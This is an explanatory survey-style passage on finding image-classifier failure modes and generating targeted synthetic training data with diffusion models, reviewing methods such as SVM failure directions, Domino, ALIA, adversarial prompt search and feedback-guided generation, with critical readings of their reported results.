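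$$\min_{w,b}\;\tfrac12\|w\|^2+C\sum_i\max\big(0,\;1-c_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\big)$$

where $x_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, and $c_i$ is $+1$ if the target model classified it correctly and $-1$ if not. The first term widens the gap between the two groups. Since a flat boundary rarely separates them perfectly, the second term charges a penalty for each point inside the gap or on the wrong side, and $C$ sets the size of the penalty. The vector $w$ is perpendicular to the boundary, so $-w$ is the failure direction. The further an image lies in that direction, the lower its decision value, $h(x)=w\cdot x+b$.

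An SVM returns a direction even when the errors have nothing in common. Jain and colleagues therefore hold back part of the validation data and test whether the SVM can predict which of those images the target model gets wrong. The score gives equal weight to the group of images the model gets right and the group it gets wrong, so a score near 50% means the errors share no feature that a linear boundary can find.

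Features from the target model's own last hidden layer work poorly for finding failure patterns. A network that fits its training data perfectly may have memorised the few unusual examples, and similar unseen images can have quite different features. An SVM fitted to these features mostly reproduced the model's own confidence, and it labelled every training image as correctly classified. Features from a separate network trained on ImageNet worked almost as well as CLIP's, so the main requirement seems to be independence from the target model's training data.

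A larger test in *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) partly supports this. The classifier's own features were nearly 15 points worse than CLIP's at recovering known groups of errors in natural images. The gap was much smaller when the errors came from a spurious correlation, probably because a classifier that relies on a misleading clue has to represent it somewhere.

### Ranking, captioning and drawing

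The SVM's decision value ranks images from hardest to easiest, which is enough to pick useful photographs from an unused pool or to find training images that should get more weight.

It can also rank captions. Let $r$ be the embedding of a generic caption, such as "a photo of a giraffe", and $c$ the embedding of a more specific one, such as "a photo of a giraffe at night". The method scores the normalised difference

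$$\hat c=\frac{c-r}{\|c-r\|}$$

so that only the added detail counts. The candidate with the lowest decision value becomes the description of the failure mode, and a diffusion model can use it as a prompt.

Some diffusion models generate images directly from CLIP embeddings, and with these the caption is unnecessary. If $\theta$ is the angle between $r$ and $-w$ (scaled to length 1), the embedding

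$$z=\frac{\sin((1-\alpha)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,r+\frac{\sin(\alpha\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,(-w)$$

lies a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the generic caption to the failure direction. Jain and colleagues usually set $\alpha$ to 0.1, which is a turn of 9 degrees if the two start at right angles. For cats, this produced white cats on grass. The target model did worse on images rotated this way than on generic ones, and better on images rotated the opposite way. In 2022, though, the diffusion models that accepted such embeddings were either closed or trained on less data, so the training experiments used captions.

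### Old and young faces

To test whether the method could find a known bias, Jain and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on an unbalanced set of CelebA faces. The classifier labeled faces "old" or "young", and its training set had about 25,000 old men and 25,000 young women but only 6,200 each of old women and young men. It learned to use gender as a clue to age. Its accuracy was over 90% on old men and young women, 54% on old women and 57% on young men.

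The two hard groups made up 33% of the data but 89% of the faces that the SVM flagged as likely errors. Judging by the classifier's accuracies, only about 70% of its actual errors came from those groups, so the flagged faces were a purer sample of the failure mode than the errors were. The SVM's flat boundary is an advantage here because it can't fit every one-off mistake.

The roughly 300 candidate captions each combined an age, a gender and a facial feature. For the class "old", the three hardest captions all described a young woman, for example "a photo of a young woman who has an oval face". These captions get the gender right but the age wrong. A diffusion model would turn them into pictures of young women, and the loop would label those pictures "old". Jain and colleagues didn't generate training images from these captions. When they later generated training images for CIFAR-10, every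 candidate caption contained the name of its class.

Giving the flagged training images more weight also did little to fix the failure mode. Doubling their weight raised accuracy from 54.2% to 56.8% on old women and from 56.8% to 59.0% on young men. Doubling the weight of everyone in the two groups, using the true gender labels, was only slightly better, at 56.9% and 60.0%.

### Beavers, and white cats on grass

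The captions did better on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes in 20 superclasses of five. Jain and colleagues removed three quarters of the training images of one class in each superclass, such as beavers among the aquatic mammals, and trained a model to predict the superclass. The hardest caption named the depleted class in 80% of superclasses, and one of the two hardest did in 95%. Guessing among five captions would give 20% and 40%. The depleted classes were ones on which an earlier model had already done worst, which made the test slightly easier.

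Adding 100 real photographs per superclass raised overall accuracy from 69.6% to 72.0% when they were chosen by decision value, to 71.6% when chosen by the model's confidence, and to 71.2% when chosen at random. The photographs chosen by decision value also helped the depleted classes most.

Jain and colleagues tested generated images on CIFAR-10, using a deliberately weak classifier trained on a fifth of the data. For each class, they used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to generate 100 images from the hardest caption, then retrained only the classifier's last layer on the original and generated images together. CIFAR-10 has no labels for subgroups such as "white cat on grass", so they measured accuracy on the real test photographs closest to each caption in CLIP's space. Accuracy on the photographs closest to the hardest captions rose more than it did with 100 images generated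 from the generic caption. Images generated from the easiest captions showed no such advantage over generic ones on the photographs closest to those captions.

Overall accuracy fell in every case, from 79.1% to 78.4% with generic images, 78.5% with easy ones and 77.8% with hard ones. The hard images improved accuracy on the group they targeted but lowered it the most on other images. Whether they are worth using depends on how common white cats on grass are in the images the model will be used on.

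### What the direction can miss

The SVM learns from the classifier's mistakes on labelled photographs, so a failure that never occurs in the validation set cannot affect the direction it finds. Rare failures can still affect it, and the method found the gender bias even when the validation faces were as skewed as the training faces, with four times as many from the easy groups as from the hard ones. A very accurate classifier makes few mistakes for the SVM to learn from, so the main CIFAR-10 experiments used a weak one.

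The method also finds only one failure direction per class. If the camera-trap classifier misses both giraffes at night and giraffes behind bushes, a single boundary has to blend the two patterns or mostly reflect the more common one. Jain and colleagues list separating such patterns as future work.

The captions can describe only features that someone thought to list. For CIFAR-10 cats, the 99 captions combined eight colours (or none) with ten settings (or none), so ranking them could never identify "upside down" as a failure mode. The SVM's direction doesn't have this limit. Among chest X-rays without fluid around the lungs, it picked out blurrier, darker images. The dataset's records suggested that this was because many were taken in a position often used for patients too ill to stand. That position accounted for 38% of the X-rays in the class, 55% of the classifier's errors and 60% of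 the images that the SVM flagged.

The method counts as closed-loop generation because different mistakes automatically lead to different prompts, but it runs the loop only once. It doesn't measure the loss on the new images before training on them, or fit a new SVM to the retrained model to check whether the failure is gone or another has replaced it.

### Other ways of grouping errors

Domino, the method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, can find several failure modes in one class. It also starts from CLIP embeddings, but it fits a mixture of bell curves to the data by maximising

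$$\sum_i\log\sum_j P(j)\,P(z_i\,|\,j)\,P(y_i\,|\,j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\,|\,j)^{\gamma}$$

where $z_i$ is an image's embedding, $y_i$ its label, $\hat y_i$ the target model's prediction and $j$ a group. With $\gamma=0$, the groups contain images that look alike. Raising $\gamma$ favours groups with the same kind of error, such as giraffes that the model takes for elephants. Domino then finds the phrase closest to each group's average embedding, after subtracting the average for the class.

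Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 problems covering photographs, X-rays and recordings of brain activity, each with a planted group of examples that the model handled poorly. Domino identified the planted group in 36% of the problems, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It did best when the group was rare in training or had wrong labels. When the cause was a spurious correlation, sorting images by true and predicted label worked better.

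Jain and colleagues report that their SVM identified the hard faces more consistently than Domino did, and that Domino's captions could be oddly specific, such as "a photo of carole lombard". But they compared the methods on a spurious correlation, which is Domino's weakest case. The SVM is probably better for a class with one dominant bias, and Domino for a class with several unrelated problems.

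A convincing description can still be wrong. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed groups of images to 15 computer science students, who wrote down where they thought an object detector was failing. The researchers collected new photographs matching each description and counted it as correct if the detector's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 points below its accuracy for that kind of object. Of the descriptions based on Domino's groups, 73% were correct, compared with 49% for another grouping method, PlaneSpot, and 35% for randomly chosen errors. Only Domino's advantage over randomly chosen errors was statistically significant.

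For three quarters of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, the students disagreed about what the images had in common. How well a description fitted the images in its group also did not predict whether it was correct. A tool that looks for errors can group the few snowy stop signs that a detector misses, even if the detector handles most snowy stop signs well. Jain and colleagues guard against this by measuring accuracy on the test photographs closest to each caption.

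In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) trace such problems to CLIP's space, which mixes many attributes together. They reverse the order by describing the images before looking for failures. GPT proposes attributes of the object, the background and the whole image, and the program tags every photograph with them. It then looks for combinations of tags on which accuracy is low, ignoring those with fewer than ten photographs, so every group has a clear description. HiBug2 also predicts failures that the validation set lacks, partly by substituting tags, and classifiers lost up to 64.6% of their performance on the predicted groups. To repair a classifier, HiBug2 selects real images from a pool instead of generating them.

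### Backgrounds from a language model

Language models can also write the list of candidate captions. Chegini and Feizi (2023), in *Identifying and Mitigating Model Failures through Few-shot CLIP-aided Diffusion Generation*, asked ChatGPT for uncommon backgrounds for each ImageNet class, such as deserts, caves and volcanic areas for sea lions. CLIP matched each misclassified photograph to the closest background, and Stable Diffusion generated images of the class against the backgrounds matched most often. They then retrained the classifier's last layer with the new images at half weight. CLIP assigns a background even when the background had nothing to do with the error, so some of these diagnoses must be spurious.

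Half of the misclassified photographs were used to choose backgrounds, and the rest were held out. The model had misclassified every held-out photograph, so its accuracy on them began at zero. The control used images generated from the class name alone.

| Classifier | Test accuracy before | After, chosen backgrounds | After, class name only | Held-out failures fixed, chosen backgrounds | Held-out failures fixed, class name only |
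|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 62.4% | 64.1% | 62.4% | 21.3% | 11.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.3% | 76.7% | 76.6% | 27.2% | 10.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.6% | 82.4% | 81.8% | 28.2% | 8.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 67.9% | 68.7% | 67.7% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| SwAV ResNet-50 | 42.5% | 43.8% | 42.7% | 12.7% | 6.2% |

Chosen backgrounds fix about two to three times as many held-out failures as the control, which is good evidence that the diagnosis helps. But Chegini and Feizi's headline figure of about 21% is too high for several of their 40 models, and the test accuracies are much less impressive.

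ResNet-50 got 23.7% of the test photographs wrong. If retraining had fixed 27.2% of those errors, as it did in the held-out set, accuracy would have risen by 6.4 points. It rose by 0.4 points, so retraining probably caused new errors on about 6% of all the test photographs, or 8% of those that the classifier had previously got right. Testing only on failures can't detect these new errors, because it leaves out every photograph that the classifier had previously got right.

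Models of the same type also tended to fail on the same photographs, and the shared failures typically made up more than 80% of all their failures. When Chegini and Feizi generated images from a single model's failures and used them for the whole family, ResNet-50 fixed 21.1% of its held-out failures. Its gain over the control was roughly five eighths of the gain it got from images based on its own failures. Jain and colleagues similarly found that captions derived from one network's mistakes on ImageNet described groups of images that were also hard for quite different networks.

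### Editing real photographs

A caption specifies one detail and the diffusion model generates the rest, so the new images can differ from real ones in ways unrelated to the failure. *SafeFix* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from real training photographs instead. A vision-language model proposes attributes, and the program flags values that are both rare and associated with low accuracy. A diffusion model guided by the outlines of the original photograph changes only those attributes. A second vision-language model then checks the new attribute and the label, and 70% to 80% of the images pass.

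For a ResNet that detects lipstick in CelebA photographs, training with 1,000 edited images raised accuracy from 90.7% to 91.7%, while prompts based on the same kind of diagnosis gave 90.9%. For a vision transformer, the two methods gave nearly the same accuracy, 87.7% and 87.6%. Xu and colleagues measured these accuracies on the same validation set they used for the diagnosis, so the results for both methods may be too high.

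One experiment tested whether it helps to know which group a model fails on. Red hair and yellow hair were both rare in the data, but a classifier built on CLIP did badly only on yellow hair. Adding yellow-haired faces raised accuracy on that group by 5.14 points, while adding red-haired faces lowered accuracy on red hair by 0.81 points. Overall accuracy rose by a similar amount in both cases, so the diagnosis helped improve accuracy on the failing group but made little difference to the overall gain.

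### Teachers that ask for data

Given a list of a model's errors, a language model can group them, caption the groups and write prompts for new images, then repeat these steps after each round of training. In Khan, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' *DataEnvGym* (2024), GPT-4o acts as the teacher of a smaller vision-language model. It uses the student's errors to write descriptions of new images, which a diffusion model generates, along with questions about them. The student trains on these images and questions and is tested again, and the teacher uses the new errors in the next round, which fully closes the loop.

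In the control, the teacher sees random training examples instead of the student's errors. One version of the task works differently, because the teacher only divides the examples among a tree of skills. There, the control chooses at random between adding narrower skills and reallocating examples among the existing ones. On GQA, a benchmark of questions about photographs, the student began at 44.2%:

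| Teacher's task | Without the student's errors | With the student's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Write any examples it likes | 43.5% | 47.9% |
| Write examples for a list of skills | 43.5% | 48.2% |
| Divide the examples among a tree of skills | 49.5% | 49.8% |

Feedback added more than four points when the teacher was unconstrained. With the tree, which spreads the examples over many narrow skills, the best results came with almost no feedback. As with random augmentation, most of the gain seems to have come from good coverage. Feedback mattered more on NaturalBench, a harder set of visual questions, where the tree was not tested. The share of questions that the student answered correctly for both images in a pair rose from 3.9% to 26.0% with feedback and to 11.0% without it.

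Khan and colleagues also found that the gains for a student learning mathematics were largest at a difficulty of around 3.5 on a scale of 1 to 5 and close to zero for the hardest skill, so the weakest skills were not the best ones to train. The teacher may write poor examples of very hard skills, or the student may not be ready for good ones.

*Learning from Reasoning Failures via Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) selects questions that the weaker model gets wrong and a stronger model gets right, which screens out many questions with no clear answer. The stronger model then explains each error and writes new questions and image prompts. In *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026), the teacher model also writes its own tests and keeps a catalogue of weaknesses, each with a severity score, that determines the later training data. These tests can reveal failures that the SVM cannot find because they are missing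 from the existing labelled data.

### Mistakes that were not mistakes

All these methods assume that when the model and the label disagree, the model is wrong. Qi and Wang (2026), in *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, checked this for Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, using pairs of yes-or-no questions generated from the annotations of real photographs. Of 100 sampled pairs that the model had failed, 45 were clear model errors, 18 were ambiguous and 37 had a wrong label. Wrong labels are more common among failures than in the full dataset because a correct answer counts as a failure when the label is wrong.

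Three other AI models answered each question without seeing the label, and a pair was kept only if the majority agreed with its label. Training on the verified failures fixed 82.8% of held-out failures and raised accuracy on ordinary pairs, which a person had labelled separately, from 87.4% to 92.4%. Training on unverified failures lowered accuracy on the ordinary pairs to 80.8%.

Even with verification, a model could improve on held-out failures while getting worse on ordinary questions of the same type. The model fixed 88.9% of its held-out failures on questions containing a negation, such as whether there is no toaster in the picture, but its accuracy on ordinary negation questions fell from 88.7% to 79.7%. Most of that loss came from questions about absent objects, which were rare among the failures it had trained on.

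Qi and Wang also trained the model on verified pairs chosen regardless of whether it had failed on them. Training on failures instead fixed 8.5 points more of the held-out failures. On ordinary pairs the advantage was 0.8 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 2.5, so there may have been no advantage.

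## Searching the prompts of a diffusion model

The SVM method finds a caption for photographs that the target model has already got wrong. Yeo and colleagues instead adjust the diffusion model's prompt using the gradient of the target model's loss on the generated images.

### A larger search space

The other generators each cover a narrow range of images, but text-to-image models learn from very large collections of captioned pictures, so one model can depict a giraffe in snow, at dusk or in an oil painting. The search is therefore more likely to find the target model's real errors, but it can also produce a vast number of images that no camera trap will ever record.

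Words are awkward to search because there is no small step from "snow" to "dusk". But a text-to-image model first splits a prompt into tokens (words or parts of words) and replaces each with a list of numbers, its embedding. Yeo and colleagues keep the diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, fixed and write prompts made of invented tokens whose embeddings can take any values. The search looks for

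$$\max_{v}\;\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim g(y,v)}\;L\big(f_w(x),y\big)$$

where $v$ holds the embeddings and $g(y,v)$ is the range of images that the diffusion model produces for label $y$ with that prompt. The average matters here. One prompt serves many images, so a single unlucky picture counts for little, and the search has to find a style or setting that is hard across the board. The result is close to a failure mode, though nobody can read it, since the invented tokens correspond to no words. People have to look at the images instead.

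### Holding the label fixed

For the camera-trap task, each generated image starts from a real training photograph and a mask marking the animal's pixels. After every denoising step, the program puts the animal back:

$$z_t\;\leftarrow\;m\odot z_t^{\text{orig}}+(1-m)\odot z_t$$

Here $z_t$ is the partly denoised image, $z_t^{\text{orig}}$ is the original photograph with a matching amount of noise, and $m$ is 1 on the animal and 0 elsewhere. At the end, the program also pastes in the animal's original pixels, so the search can change only the surroundings.

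In depth estimation, the label is the distance from the camera to every point in the picture, so keeping a single object unchanged would not keep the label correct. Yeo and colleagues use ControlNet, an add-on that makes Stable Diffusion follow a given depth map.

Both safeguards can fail, because the search can raise the loss by producing images that don't match their labels instead of images that are hard for the target model. With depth maps, it found prompts that made the diffusion model ignore the map, so the target model's error was large only because the label was wrong. With camera traps, the giraffe stayed intact inside its mask, but an elephant appeared beside it. Yeo and colleagues call this alignment collapse and use three remedies.

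One approach is to stop the search early. For the U-Net, one of the two depth networks, the search ends when the loss reaches 0.08, about three times the network's loss on ordinary images.

Another method, SDEdit, starts from the original photograph rather than from pure noise. It adds noise to the photograph and then denoises it, so much of the layout survives. The amount of added noise controls how far the new image can depart from the original.

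For the camera traps, they replaced the loss with uncertainty. The search minimises

$$-\frac{1}{7}\sum_{k=1}^{7}\log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the classifier gives to label $k$. This is lowest, at 1.95, when all seven labels are equally likely. Suppose an elephant has appeared next to the giraffe, and the classifier gives "elephant" 0.94 and every other label 0.01. The ordinary loss for "giraffe" is 4.6, against 1.95 for a well-camouflaged giraffe that leaves the classifier with no idea, so loss maximisation prefers the elephant. The uncertainty score is 3.96 with the elephant and 1.95 with the camouflage, so the new search prefers the camouflage. Besnier and colleagues' GAN search has a similar effect, since it stops making an image harder once the leading classes tie.

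The camera-trap results below therefore come from making the classifier unsure, which is not quite the same as making it wrong.

### Steering towards the target

Yeo and colleagues also reward images for resembling the target. They measure the resemblance in CLIP's shared space for images and text, and the search minimises

$$\lambda_t\,\big\|E_t(v)-e_t\big\|^2-\lambda_i\cos\big(E_i(x),e_i\big)$$

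alongside its adversarial objective. $E_t$ and $E_i$ are CLIP's embeddings of the prompt and the generated image, $e_t$ is the average embedding of some written descriptions of the target, and $e_i$ is the average embedding of some photographs from it. The weights $\lambda_t$ and $\lambda_i$ can be zero, so either kind of information is enough.

For the camera traps, they divided the test photographs into four groups (two locations, by day and by night). They took 64 unlabelled photographs from each group and searched for one prompt per group. The first 2,000 of the 10,000 steps used only the CLIP signal, which brought the prompt into the right region before the search began to make it harder.

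A developer who has already installed a camera can easily collect such photographs. But the earlier loss-maximising methods did not have them, so a gain from the combined method may come as much from knowing where the model will be used as from knowing its errors.

### ALIA, an open-loop rival

The natural comparison is a method that knows the destination and ignores the errors. Dunlap, Umino and colleagues (2023), in *Diversify Your Vision Datasets with Automatic Diffusion-Based Augmentation*, introduced one called ALIA:

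1. A captioning model describes every training photograph.
2. GPT-4 receives 200 of the captions and condenses them into fewer than ten descriptions of settings that don't mention the class, such as "in a forest in the dark".
3. Stable Diffusion edits the training photographs to match each description.
4. CLIP removes edits that no longer look like an animal at all.
5. A classifier trained on the original photographs removes any edit on which it is very confident.

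The last step discards edited images that the classifier labels with confidence. If the label is right, the edit probably changed too little for the image to be worth adding. If it is wrong, the edit has probably turned the animal into a different kind of animal. The remaining images are of middling difficulty. This filtering is a form of feedback, but it only removes finished images. The classifier's errors never change what ALIA generates, so ALIA is still open-loop.

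On the camera-trap task, ALIA raised accuracy from 67.5% to 84.9%. None of the four alternatives exceeded 77.6%, including adding about 2,000 real photographs from locations outside the training set. Dunlap and colleagues point out that ALIA had an advantage because its descriptions came from photographs of the test locations without animals.

The results elsewhere are weaker. Dunlap and colleagues later posted a notice on their code page about a bug in how they saved trained models. In the rerun experiments, traditional augmentation beat ALIA at telling bird species apart, and generating images from text alone beat ALIA on pictures of aircraft when the classifier was a ResNet-50. They replaced the aircraft dataset with Waterbirds because of various problems. On Waterbirds, ALIA improved class-balanced accuracy by 7% over other augmentation methods, according to *A Survey on Data Augmentation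 in Large Model Era* (2024).

### Birds on the wrong background

The Waterbirds dataset consists of images of birds pasted onto landscapes. In the version that Yeo and colleagues used, the 1,139 training images show waterbirds only on water and landbirds only on land, so a classifier can label them all correctly from the background alone. The test images contain all four combinations. Yeo and colleagues added between about 50 and 839 generated images and compared several kinds of prompt.

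Prompts that only maximised the loss produced images that looked unlike the test photographs. They did about as well as the generic prompt "nature" when few images were added, and worse than it when more were added. ALIA's descriptions consistently did better than "nature". Combining the loss with those descriptions gave the best accuracy when few images were added.

This last result is the paper's best example of how feedback helps. ALIA uses the same descriptions for both kinds of bird, so some of its images show waterbirds on water, which the training set already has. The combined search finds separate prompts for each kind. The descriptions keep it to plausible backgrounds, and the classifier's loss steers it towards those on which the classifier fails. It therefore mostly produced the combinations missing from the training set, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

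The form of the guidance matters a good deal too. Accuracy was 84.0% with written descriptions as the target but 77.3% with photographs.

### Changing the target model

For the camera traps, Yeo and colleagues ran the combined search once against a ResNet-50 and once against a ViT-B/16, then trained both classifiers on each set of images. The figures are test accuracies averaged over three runs.

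| Images added to the training set | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| From a generic prompt | 72.94% | 73.07% |
| From a search against ResNet-50 | 83.97% | 72.61% |
| From a search against ViT-B/16 | 83.87% | 77.21% |

The ViT's images improved the ResNet by 11 points, but the ResNet's images left the ViT slightly below its score with the generic prompt. Yeo and colleagues' claim that data made for one model can still significantly improve another therefore holds in only one direction.

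The ResNet gained as much from images aimed at another model's errors as from images aimed at its own, so its whole gain could come from the CLIP guidance or from the images being harder in general, rather than from the closed loop. Only the ViT column suggests that targeting a model's own errors helps, by 4.6 points.

Hardness transfers quite well, at least between the two depth networks. The U-Net's loss (multiplied by 100) rose from 2.55 on ordinary images to 7.63 on images made to be hard for it, and to 7.17 on images made to be hard for the other network, a transformer called DPT. It is unclear whether images that are hard for both models are also useful for training both.

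The closed loop needed fewer images than ALIA. Cutting the added images from 2,224 to 556 lowered the score by 9 points with ALIA's prompts and by 1 to 3 points with either kind of adversarial prompt. The closed loop's advantage with all 2,224 images is doubtful. Yeo and colleagues found their method better than ALIA, but they ran ALIA without its filtering step because they considered that step unusable on their own adversarial images and wanted to treat both methods alike. Filtering adds about 2 points on this task. ALIA's published 84.9%, with filtering and the same number of images, is slightly above the closed loop's 84.0%, although the two training procedures differ.

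### Depth estimation

The depth experiments test loss maximisation without guidance. The U-Net had been trained on photographs of rooms, and Yeo and colleagues measured its error on clean photographs, on two families of artificial corruption, and on Replica, a separate dataset of indoor scenes. The second family, 3D corruptions, accounts for the shape of the scene, so fog, for example, thickens with distance. All errors are multiplied by 100.

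| Extra training images | Clean | Corruptions | 3D corruptions | Replica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.35 | 4.93 | 4.79 | 5.38 |
| Generic prompt ("room") | 2.47 | 5.03 | 4.17 | 5.30 |
| Random embeddings | 2.38 | 4.96 | 4.11 | 5.14 |
| Loss-maximising prompts | 2.49 | 4.36 | 4.02 | 5.12 |
| The same, starting from the original image | 2.59 | 4.20 | 3.88 | 4.96 |
| Deep augmentation | 2.42 | 4.24 | 3.70 | 5.01 |
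| Style augmentation | 2.42 | 4.15 | 3.85 | 5.16 |

Random embeddings are the fairest control because they come from the same search space but use no feedback. On ordinary corruptions they did not reduce the error, so the whole fall from 4.93 to 4.36 came from the search. On 3D corruptions, random embeddings gave 0.68 of the 0.77 improvement, and on Replica 0.24 of the 0.26. Starting the search from the original image lowered all three errors further, but that variant has no random version for comparison. Both searches made the network worse on clean photographs, as did every other addition.

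The methods in the last two rows need no text-to-image model and no search. Deep augmentation passes a photograph through an image-to-image network while perturbing the network's internal values, and style augmentation renders the photograph in another style. Yeo and colleagues describe both as comparable to their own method on the U-Net, and both worsen results on clean photographs less than that method does. With DPT, style augmentation was better than the search on both families of corruption (2.80 against 3.35, and 3.10 against 3.25, on that network's own scale).

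Adding CLIP guidance helped with some corruptions, but not consistently. For blur, as few as ten extra images made a large difference. The diffusion model couldn't produce certain corruptions at all, partly because a word like "noise" is too ambiguous.

Yeo and colleagues also tested whether repeating the loop helps, by comparing eight rounds of searching, generating and training with a single round that used the same total number of prompts and images. The first of the eight rounds brought the largest improvement, and the final error was about the same as after the single round. New adversarial prompts also became harder to find unless each round used more tokens than the last. Training on prompts of one length seems to protect the network against other prompts of that length, but less well against longer ones. In Dunn and colleagues' digit experiment, by contrast, the GAN could still fool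 the classifier as easily after 30 rounds of training as before.

The search takes a lot of compute because the gradient has to pass back through every denoising step. The search therefore uses only five steps per image, while the final images use 15. One prompt still takes about 30 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, so the 32 prompts for the U-Net took around 16 hours, not including the time to generate the 80,000 training images.

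### Steering single images

The gradient can also act on each image while it forms, with no search over prompts. Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2023), in *Feedback-guided Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Classification*, did this for datasets in which some classes have very few photographs. A diffusion model removes noise by moving the image in the direction that makes it more probable, and they add a term to that direction:

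$$\nabla_x\log p(x)+\gamma\,\nabla_x\log p(y\,|\,x)+\omega\,\nabla_x C(x,y,f_w)$$

The first two terms come from the diffusion model and steer generation towards a realistic image of class $y$. The third steers it towards images that score highly on a criterion $C$, which comes from the target model. Classifiers work poorly on half-denoised images, so the method applies $C$ to the diffusion model's current estimate of the finished image. It does this at six of the 30 steps, which avoids running the whole chain for every correction.

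The three criteria tried were the target model's loss, the entropy of its answer (how unsure it is), and a hardness score that measures how far the image's features lie from the average for its class. The generator also received a real photograph of the class, because a class name alone can be ambiguous. "Sorrel", for instance, produced pictures of the plant, but in the dataset it refers to the horse. The main test added 1.3 million generated images to ImageNet-LT, a subset of ImageNet with 5 to 1,280 photographs per class.

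| Feedback | Accuracy, all classes | Accuracy, classes with fewer than 20 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9% | 51.1% |
| Hardness score | 56.7% | 57.3% |
| Loss | 60.4% | 54.1% |
| Entropy | 64.7% | 59.1% |

This is one of the most direct tests of whether a model should train on the images it does worst on. Raising the loss helped by 1.5 points, and raising uncertainty helped by 5.8. A separate comparison on validation photographs, with the rest of the generation method unchanged, gave similar gains of 2.0 and 5.5 points. The elephant example suggests why raising uncertainty helped more. When a model is confidently wrong about a generated image, the loss is very high but the entropy is low, and the image itself is often wrong.

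Askari-Hemmat and colleagues tested feedback on NICO++, a dataset of photographs of 60 kinds of animal and object in six settings, such as autumn or dim light. Accuracy on the worst combination of object and setting, averaged over five runs, was 32.7% with generated images but no feedback, 45.6% with loss feedback and 49.2% with entropy feedback. Average accuracy over all the images fell slightly, from 86.0% without feedback to 84.6% with loss and 85.3% with entropy. The comparison may overstate the benefit of feedback, since they describe the control as using text prompts alone, without the real photograph. Raising the feedback strength $\omega$ from 0.03 to 0.05 reduced the worst-group accuracy with entropy from 49.2% to 42.1%.

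Steering raised the time per image from 3.8 to 21.9 seconds on an older graphics card, so the same generator could have made almost six ordinary images in the time it took to make one steered image. The experiments don't include a comparison at equal generation time, but they do include Fill-Up, an open-loop method that reached 63.7% on ImageNet-LT with twice as many generated images, only a point below entropy feedback.

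*Iterative Online Image Synthesis via Diffusion Model for Imbalanced Classification* (2024) uses the gradient of a classifier that is still in training to make each image more recognisable as its class. The classifier's feedback therefore guides generation during training, but it produces typical examples rather than hard ones.

### Deliberate practice

The 2023 method takes feedback once, from a fully trained classifier. Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, repeat it throughout training and use no real training photographs at all:

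1. The diffusion model generates an ordinary set of images, and a classifier starts training on them.
2. When accuracy on real validation photographs stops improving, the diffusion model generates a new batch, steered towards images on which the current classifier is unsure.
3. The new batch joins the old images and training resumes.
4. After the last batch, training finishes with a falling learning rate.

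With the same number of training steps, 640,000 images made this way gave higher accuracy on ImageNet than 13 million made in advance. On a 100-class subset, 400,000 images matched 3 million. A steered image takes 1.82 times as long to generate, so the total generation time for ImageNet is about 11 times shorter.

They justify the preference for uncertain examples with a simplified model in which the data follow a Gaussian distribution in many dimensions and a flat boundary determines the labels. A linear classifier trains only on examples within a distance $\xi$ of a reference boundary. They derive its exact test error in the limit of many dimensions and many examples, and show that keeping only the examples near the boundary reduces the amount of data needed, but that discarding too many increases the error. The benefit also depends on how well the reference boundary agrees with the true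 one, so they argue for updating it as the classifier learns. The model assumes that every label is correct and that the training and test data come from the same distribution, which are the two assumptions generated images are most likely to violate.

In one experiment, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues added 130,000 images to an initial 130,000, either by steering the generator toward uncertain images or by generating up to 2.4 million ordinary images and keeping the most uncertain ones. Images from the two methods had much the same effect. Accuracy rose as the preference for uncertain images grew stronger and then fell, probably because the most uncertain images included harmful outliers. Steering took about a fifth as much computation as generating and discarding.

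They also tracked images that the classifier got wrong when they were added, and found that it had made fewer errors on them earlier in training. Which images are hard therefore changes as the classifier learns, which is a reason to refresh the feedback. But they didn't measure the benefit of refreshing, because they didn't compare refreshed feedback with the same number of images steered by an early classifier.

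Real photographs still produce far better classifiers on ImageNet. The best classifier trained with feedback, on 9.1 million generated images, reached 55.1%, while one trained on 1.3 million real photographs reached 82.6%. An earlier open-loop method had reached 54% with 64 million generated images. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions, the classifier trained with feedback scored 57.2% and the one trained on real photographs scored 44.6%. Most of that advantage comes from the diffusion model, not the feedback, because the open-loop method had already reached 52.5% there.

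### Agents that train the generator

In a loop from October 2026, the target model is the text-to-image model itself. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, use language models to find out what an image generator does badly and to write the prompts it trains on next. An agent first writes 2,609 test prompts, each with a checklist. For a prompt about two cream-coloured puppies on a steel table, the checklist asks whether there are exactly two puppies and whether they are cream-coloured. Each round then goes as follows:

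1. The generator makes images for 120 of the test prompts, and GPT-4.1-mini marks every item on their checklists as passed or failed.
2. GPT-5.4 reads the results, looks for recurring weaknesses such as counting or lettering, and writes 480 new prompts. Most of them target the weaknesses, and the rest cover things the generator already does fairly well or very well.
3. The generator trains for 20 steps of reinforcement learning, in which the reward for an image is the share of its checklist that it passes.

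This method has no label to preserve, because the checklist comes from the prompt and the generator has to satisfy it. The risk is instead that the grader makes mistakes and the generator learns from them. Five separate benchmarks provide some protection against that. The table gives average scores on them, out of 100, for a generator called Lens.

| Training prompts | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 57.1 |
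| Written by human experts | 68.6 |
| APT, without repeating the diagnosis | 70.3 |
| APT, only the weakest abilities | 70.6 |
| APT, complete | 71.3 |

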